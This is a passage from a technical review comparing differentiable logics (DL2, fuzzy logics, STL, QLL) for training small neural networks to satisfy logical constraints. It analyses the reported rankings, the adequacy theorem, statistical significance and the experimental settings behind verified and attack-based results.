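Product logic fails because its comparisons are flat once they hold. Shadow-lifting describes how a conjunction responds to the values of its parts, but a network changes those values only through the comparisons. The gradient that reaches the network is therefore the conjunction's slope multiplied by the comparison's slope. In the toy network's bad corner, product logic's conjunction has a slope of 0.974 for "boot ≤ shirt", but that comparison already holds, so its own slope is 0 and no gradient passes through it. For comparisons that hold, shadow-lifting can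 help only if the comparisons are not flat.

The ideal test would use signed comparisons with a plain maximum for "and", which keeps the slope but removes shadow-lifting. The study did not run this combination, but QLL comes close to it at p = 10, where the smaller violation receives less than 1% of the gradient if its loss is 0.5 lower than the other. At this setting, QLL still had proofs for 88.0% of the images on clothing/footwear, compared with 97.4% at p = 1, and for 72.1% on "not both", compared with 77.9%. These drops are within the variation between runs, so nearly removing shadow-lifting did limited harm at most.

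The experiment for which Varnai and Dimarogonas introduced shadow-lifting was also inconclusive. A simulated robot had to keep visiting two regions, and a learning algorithm searched for suitable movements in 25 runs per setting. The algorithm succeeded 20% to 25% faster with the new STL score than with the plain minimum. But without guidance toward the regions, it found a feasible solution in only 60% of runs with the new score, compared with 84% with the minimum and 48% with an older shadow-lifting score. The algorithm tried random variations instead of following the score's gradient, so its results may not carry over to neural network training.

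Flinkow and colleagues qualify their conclusion because the range of truth values could have produced the same pattern. They are equally cautious about a third idea, that it helps if "and" and "or" approximate the maximum and minimum. Gödel logic uses the exact minimum and maximum, Yager logic approximates them and product logic does neither, yet all three performed about equally badly.

### What the adequacy theorem covers

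Capucci and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that lowering a QLL loss improves satisfaction. They consider DL2's main theorem of little use because it gives a logical meaning only to a loss of exactly 0, which never occurs in practice.

Their alternative is a proof system in which every proof has a numerical value. The axioms assign starting values to the network's outputs and to the label, and each rule combines the values of the steps before it. The provability of a statement is the supremum of the values of all its proofs. The adequacy theorem then says that, for a given network, input and label, and for every p:

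e^(−QLL loss of the property) = provability of the property

Every loss thus has a logical meaning, and a lower loss always means higher provability. A loss of 0 corresponds to a provability of 1, the natural boundary for truth. In the toy example, "coat ≤ shirt" has a loss of −0.5 and a provability of 1.65 at x̂, and a loss of 0.2 and a provability of 0.82 at the bad corner.

The paper also gives a yes-or-no version, in which a property counts as satisfied if its provability is above 0. This version does not distinguish safe networks from unsafe ones, because e^(−loss) is positive for every finite loss, however bad the violation.

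The theorem does not bound verified satisfaction, because it applies to one input at a time, not to a whole ball. Capucci and colleagues leave "for every input" outside the logic and rely on the attack to handle it. If the attack returns x̂ and misses the corner, the theorem is correct about x̂ but gives no information about the corner. On strong classification robustness, for every test image, DL2's loss was exactly 0 at the point its own attack returned, contrary to the objection that this never happens. DL2's theorem was therefore informative at each of those points, but Marabou still found violations elsewhere in many of the balls.

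Training also reduces the average loss over many images, not the loss on each one. With signed losses, a loss of −10 on one image can cancel losses of +1 on ten others, so the average can be low even when many images violate the property.

For classification robustness, if any wrong class scores above the true one, the sum inside the logarithm exceeds 2, so the QLL loss exceeds log(2)/p. A loss below that value, which is 0.14 at p = 5, proves that the label is correct at the point where the loss is computed. Proving the property for the whole ball would require showing that the loss stays below this value everywhere in it. Certified training computes upper bounds on the loss over the ball, but the 2026 study did not use it.

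Capucci and colleagues plan to add quantifiers to the logic, including soft ones based on integrals over the inputs. An integral might not be enough, because a violation in a tiny part of the ball refutes the property but barely changes the integral.

Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous bound linking the logical loss to satisfaction of the original property. They say the study's biggest limitation is that they cannot adequately explain QLL's results. They also describe the experiments as purely demonstrative, because the networks, datasets and properties are too small and simple to represent real applications.

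## Whether the rankings hold when the property, data, network or settings change

Flat losses may explain why DL2 and the fuzzy logics trail QLL, but they give no basis for ranking the five older logics against each other. None of the five stays near the top when researchers change the property, the dataset or the training settings, which suggests that none is generally the best.

### The order in every experiment

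The table below lists the logics from best to worst by the share of test cases that satisfied the property. It includes an intermediate version of the traffic-sign experiment, which Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan presented in a 2024 poster, *Differentiable Logics for Machine Learning*. It leaves out the trial by Ślusarz and colleagues, who published their results only as a graph.

An equals sign marks a tie. "Fuzzy" marks a result shared by all four fuzzy logics because the property is a single comparison. For properties with "if … then", Gödel logic uses its own implication and product logic uses the Reichenbach form. The rows for the 2023 trial show rankings on unperturbed images because the trial did not use an attack.

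| Experiment | Order by attack score | Order by proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, class similarity, Fashion-MNIST (no attack) | Łukasiewicz, product, Gödel, DL2, Yager | – |
| 2023, class similarity, CIFAR-10 (no attack) | Łukasiewicz, Gödel, product, Yager, DL2 | – |
| 2023, traffic-sign groups (no attack) | Łukasiewicz, product, DL2, Yager, Gödel | – |
| 2024, traffic-sign groups, ε = 0.6 | Gödel, Yager, DL2, product, Łukasiewicz | – |
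| 2025, traffic-sign groups, ε = 16/255 | Łukasiewicz, Gödel, Yager, product, DL2 | – |
| 2025, even and odd digits, MNIST | Product, Łukasiewicz, Yager, Gödel, DL2 | – |
| 2025, class similarity, CIFAR-10 | Łukasiewicz, Gödel, DL2, Yager, product | – |
| 2025, drone, output between two limits | DL2, Yager, Gödel = Łukasiewicz = product | – |
| 2026, classification robustness, MNIST | Own loss: Gödel, product, Yager, Łukasiewicz, DL2. QLL loss: DL2, Gödel = product, Łukasiewicz = Yager | DL2, then the other four at 0% |
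| 2026, dice, exactly one | Own loss: Łukasiewicz = product, Yager, DL2, Gödel. QLL loss: Yager, DL2, product, Łukasiewicz, Gödel | Łukasiewicz, product = Yager, DL2, Gödel |
| 2026, dice, not both | Own loss: Yager, Łukasiewicz, product, DL2, Gödel. QLL loss: Yager, DL2, product, Gödel = Łukasiewicz | DL2, product, Gödel = Łukasiewicz, Yager |
| 2025, dice, no opposite faces | DL2, Gödel = product | All three at 0% |
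| 2024 and 2025, standard robustness: traffic signs, MNIST (ε = 0.4), Fashion-MNIST | Fuzzy, DL2 | – |
| 2025, standard robustness, MNIST (ε = 0.3) | DL2, fuzzy (0.2 points apart) | – |
| 2025, drone, Lipschitz robustness | Fuzzy, DL2 | – |
| 2025, drone, pitch up | DL2, fuzzy | – |
| 2025, drone, pitch down | DL2 = fuzzy | – |
| 2025, drone, pitch down (companion study) | – | Gödel, DL2 |
| 2025, strong classification robustness, MNIST | DL2 = fuzzy, at 100% | DL2, fuzzy |

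Each of the five logics ranks first in at least one row of the attack column and last in at least one other. Łukasiewicz logic has the best record in that column, ranking first in five of the seven image experiments from 2023 to 2025. But it leads in only two of them if we account for prediction accuracy by multiplying it by satisfaction.

Changing the implication within a logic can matter as much as changing the logic itself. If product logic used the Goguen implication instead of the Reichenbach one, it would drop from first to last on even and odd digits but rise from last to third on class similarity.

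The two columns also rank the logics differently. On "not both", Yager ranks first under either attack but has the fewest proofs. On MNIST, DL2 ranks last when the attack on each network uses that network's own loss, but first by number of proofs.

### Changing the property

Changing the property had its clearest effect on STL's lead over DL2, which disappeared. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on Fashion-MNIST for two robustness properties, using the same network design and an ε of 0.2 for both. Marabou proved strong classification robustness for 99.0% of images with STL and 15.2% with DL2, but it proved classification robustness for no images with either logic.

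On MNIST, DL2 overtook STL on classification robustness, 10.4% to 0%. This is weaker evidence of a reversal because the radius also doubled and DL2's average depends on one network.

In the drone experiments, the ranking of DL2 and the fuzzy logics reversed between two properties on the same data. When the output had to stay between two limits, DL2 was ahead of Gödel logic by eight of the 64 test points. On Lipschitz robustness, the fuzzy logics were ahead of DL2 by 14 test points. The shapes of the losses give a reason to expect the Lipschitz result, but each logic had only one network per property.

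The reversals in ranking on the dice are too small to interpret. DL2 ranks fourth of the five logics by proofs on "exactly one" and first on "not both", but all five are within 3 points of each other on each property.

### Changing the dataset

Few experiments keep a constraint fixed while changing the dataset, though the 2023 class-similarity test by Flinkow and colleagues nearly does. When the five logics are ranked by accuracy multiplied by constraint satisfaction, DL2 falls from second on Fashion-MNIST to last on CIFAR-10, while Gödel logic rises from last to third.

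Even this test changed more than the images. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 have different classes, so they needed different constraints. The networks trained on 10% of Fashion-MNIST but 50% of CIFAR-10. The selected weight on the logical loss fell from 3.0 on Fashion-MNIST to 1.2 on CIFAR-10 for Gödel logic, and rose from 4.0 to 6.0 for Łukasiewicz logic. The baseline satisfied the constraint for 84% of images on Fashion-MNIST and 49% on CIFAR-10, which left much more room for improvement on CIFAR-10.

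Other results were more stable across datasets. The fuzzy comparison beat DL2's comparison on standard robustness for traffic signs, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. QLL led on classification robustness for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while DL2 came second on MNIST but tied at zero on Fashion-MNIST. The evidence therefore links ranking reversals more clearly to the property than to the dataset, but it includes very few datasets.

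### The same traffic-sign constraint under different settings

The constraint on groups of traffic signs appears in three studies, and the ranking of the logics changes each time. The table gives the percentages from the 2024 poster and the ranks from the other two.

| Logic | Prediction accuracy, 2024 | Satisfaction, 2024 | Rank in 2023 | Rank in 2024 | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.73% | 22.15% | – | – | – |
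| DL2 | 31.92% | 84.12% | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Gödel | 34.76% | 99.39% | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Łukasiewicz | 34.13% | 74.54% | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Product | 28.00% | 79.76% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Yager | 33.44% | 90.06% | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Łukasiewicz logic went from first to last and back to first. The 2024 and 2025 runs used the same six groups and the same thresholds of 0.02 and 0.98, and both balanced the losses with GradNorm. Much else was different:

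| Setting | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius ε | 0.6 | 16/255, or about 0.063 |
| Search for violations | Ordinary PGD | Auto-PGD |
| Network | Apparently VGG16, a large standard image classifier | Convolutional network with a spatial transformer, which learns to realign the image |
| Batch size | Apparently 256 or 512 | 1,024 to 4,096 |
| Baseline prediction accuracy | 56.73% | 98.66% |
| Reported score | Share of cases that satisfy the constraint | Share of images that survive an attack |

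The radius alone makes these two different tasks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.6 conflicts with accurate classification:

1. As with the digits at ε = 0.5, the balls around all the photographs share one uniformly grey picture.
2. A group's total probability changes continuously across a ball. It cannot pass from at most 0.02 to at least 0.98 without violating the constraint on the way.
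3. The six totals add up to 1, so exactly one group can be at 0.98 or more for the grey picture.
4. Every photograph whose whole ball satisfies the constraint must therefore belong to that one group, according to the network.

A network that satisfied the constraint everywhere would have to put speed limits, danger signs and all other signs in the same group. The Gödel network's 99.39% therefore means either that it put nearly every sign in one group or that the attack missed many violations. Neither is a reason to prefer Gödel logic. The radius in the 2025 run was small enough that every network kept an accuracy of about 98%.

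The 2024 baseline also looks poorly trained. The same poster reports a baseline accuracy of 94.68% for a different constraint on the same dataset, and baseline accuracy should not depend much on the constraint because a baseline trains without one. In their symposium paper, Flinkow and colleagues took Gödel logic's win as evidence that theoretical properties such as shadow-lifting matter less than expected. The win is poor evidence for that conclusion because of the radius and the weak baseline.

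Results for class similarity on CIFAR-10 also depend on the settings. With the Reichenbach implication, prediction accuracy was 79.14% in 2023 and 13.06% in 2025. The formula was the same, but the later training searched a ball around each image for violations.

### What five random starts can show

Only the 2026 study reports how much scores vary between runs, so readers cannot tell whether a gap in the 2025 tables by Flinkow and colleagues is larger than chance would produce.

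Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that their spreads are equal. It divides the difference between them by the standard error of that difference. For QLL and DL2 on MNIST classification robustness, with five networks each:

t = (46.0 − 10.4) / √(23.2²/5 + 21.6²/5) = 35.6 / 14.2 = 2.51

With about 8 degrees of freedom, this gives a p-value of 0.036. If the two logics were equally good on average, a gap at least this large would appear in about 4% of such experiments. The next table applies the same test to other differences in verified satisfaction. All the QLL networks here have p = 5.

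| Comparison | Difference in points | t | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLL and DL2, classification robustness, MNIST | 35.6 | 2.51 | 0.036 | 3 to 68 |
| QLL and DL2, classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 23.2 | 5.40 | 0.006 | 11 to 35 |
| QLL and DL2, clothing/footwear | 56.2 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 32 to 80 |
| QLL and baseline, dice, exactly one | 8.5 | 1.58 | 0.16 | −4 to 21 |
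| DL2 and Gödel, classification robustness, MNIST | 10.4 | 1.08 | 0.34 | −16 to 37 |

QLL's lead over DL2 is well supported on Fashion-MNIST and clothing/footwear. On "exactly one", the data suggest that QLL may be no better than training without a logic. The largest difference in verification results among the five older logics in the 2026 study is DL2's lead over Gödel logic on MNIST, and it is not statistically significant.

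The t-test also assumes that scores are roughly bell-shaped. DL2's are not, because its average comes almost entirely from one network. QLL's average and spread imply that all five of its networks scored at least 4%, which is higher than the other four DL2 networks. A rank test, which uses only the order of the scores, gives a p-value between 0.016 and 0.095, depending on how many QLL networks also beat DL2's one successful network. QLL is therefore probably better than DL2 on this property, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

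The study compared QLL with six other logics on MNIST, and testing that many pairs raises the chance of a false positive. A simple correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below 0.008, and the t-test comparing QLL with DL2 does not meet that threshold.

Five starts per logic are enough to reveal large effects, such as the 69-point gap between DL2 and the two logics with signed losses on strong classification robustness, but too few to rank logics that are a few points apart. Given the spread in the MNIST classification robustness results, a gap must be about 33 points to be significant. Detecting a true difference of 10 points 80% of the time would take nearly 80 networks per logic. For the 8.5-point gap on "exactly one", about 17 per logic would be enough.

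The dice test set has only 68 images. The spread between runs does not show how the scores would change with other photographs, so adding more runs would not remove this uncertainty.

### How the settings could favour one logic

**Loss balancing.** In the 2023 search for the best weight on the logic loss, the weight selected for the Goguen implication on CIFAR-10 was the upper limit of the search range, so a larger one might have done better. The search also included a weight of 0, which amounts to baseline training. Yet on Fashion-MNIST, five of the eight fuzzy implications have a lower product of accuracy and satisfaction than the baseline. Either the selected weights were not the best ones, or repeated runs differed by several points.

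GradNorm avoids this search but can still treat the logics differently. Suppose the true-class logit rises from −7 to 2 and the threshold is 3. DL2's loss falls from 10 to 1, leaving 10% of its initial value, while the fuzzy loss falls from 1 to 0.2, leaving 20%. GradNorm therefore assigns the fuzzy loss a larger target gradient for the same change in the logit, unless α is 0.

The fixed gradient ratio in the 2026 study could favour QLL on classification robustness, where its loss closely resembles cross-entropy. When the gradients of two losses point in similar directions, giving one a large weight interferes less with reducing the other. DL2 might do better with a smaller weight on the logical loss.

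A different value of the Yager parameter p might have raised or lowered Yager logic's score a lot in the 2024 traffic-sign run. Łukasiewicz and Gödel logic, the two ends of the Yager family, were 25 points apart in that run, with Yager logic between them. The verified scores for Yager logic from 2026 are only for p = 2.

STL and QLL are close on "not both", and their order changes with the parameter setting. STL has more proofs than QLL when both parameters are 1 (82.4% to 77.9%), fewer at 2 (73.8% to 82.9%), more at 5 (73.5% to 69.7%) and fewer at 10 (71.5% to 72.1%). These changes are well within the variation between runs.

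**Attack strength.** Using few random starts hurts the logics with flat losses most. If violations fill 1% of a ball, two starts find one about 2% of the time, and 70 starts find one about 51% of the time. Most of the 2026 training used two starts, and the 2025 training used up to 70. This setting could therefore explain part of the difference between the studies.

The verifier's 30-second limit favours networks that are easy to settle, and it may also account for much of QLL's variation on MNIST. Across the five QLL networks, the standard deviation was 4.0 points for the share of images that survived the QLL attack, 23.2 for the share proved and 28.8 for the share left unknown. The networks seem to have been about equally robust but not equally easy to verify, so more time per image could narrow the uncertainty about QLL's lead over DL2.

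The 2023 fuzzy rule for "x ≤ y" had an extra 0.05 in the denominator, which the 2025 version dropped. The constant matters on the dice data, where the threshold is zero and the rule is flat without it. With it, a logit of 0.01 has a truth value of 0.83 and a steep gradient. Restoring the constant might help the fuzzy logics there, at least for small violations.

### What nobody has varied

The effect of network architecture on verified scores is unknown. The image networks that Marabou checked in the 2025 comparison and the 2026 study have nearly identical designs. The attack-scored experiments included other designs, but the network usually changed together with the dataset. A larger network might satisfy a property with less loss of accuracy, but the verifier would have more ReLU units to analyze.

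Several other factors remain untested in comparisons scored by proofs:

- the training radius, with the property, data and network held fixed
- the number of attack restarts in training
- the share of the gradient that each logic receives
- Yager logic with any p other than 2
- the fuzzy comparison rule with and without the constant
- a second verifier, or a much longer time limit
- all four fuzzy logics on photographs larger than 28 × 28 pixels

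Another weakness is the lack of independent replication. Thomas Flinkow is the first author of the main comparisons from 2023, 2025 and 2026. Ekaterina Komendantskaya co-wrote the 2026 study and also worked on the trial by Ślusarz and colleagues, the drone verification, and the theoretical paper *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*. A limited search found no study by an unconnected group that trains networks under several of these logics and then verifies them.

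Van Krieken and colleagues, a separate group, also found that the order of the fuzzy logics reversed when the setup changed. But they measured how accurately networks trained with few labels classified digits, and they did not use DL2 or a verifier, so their work supports the general pattern but does not replicate any of these results. The public training code makes replication easier, but a group that wrote its own implementation would also test whether the results depend on details of that code.
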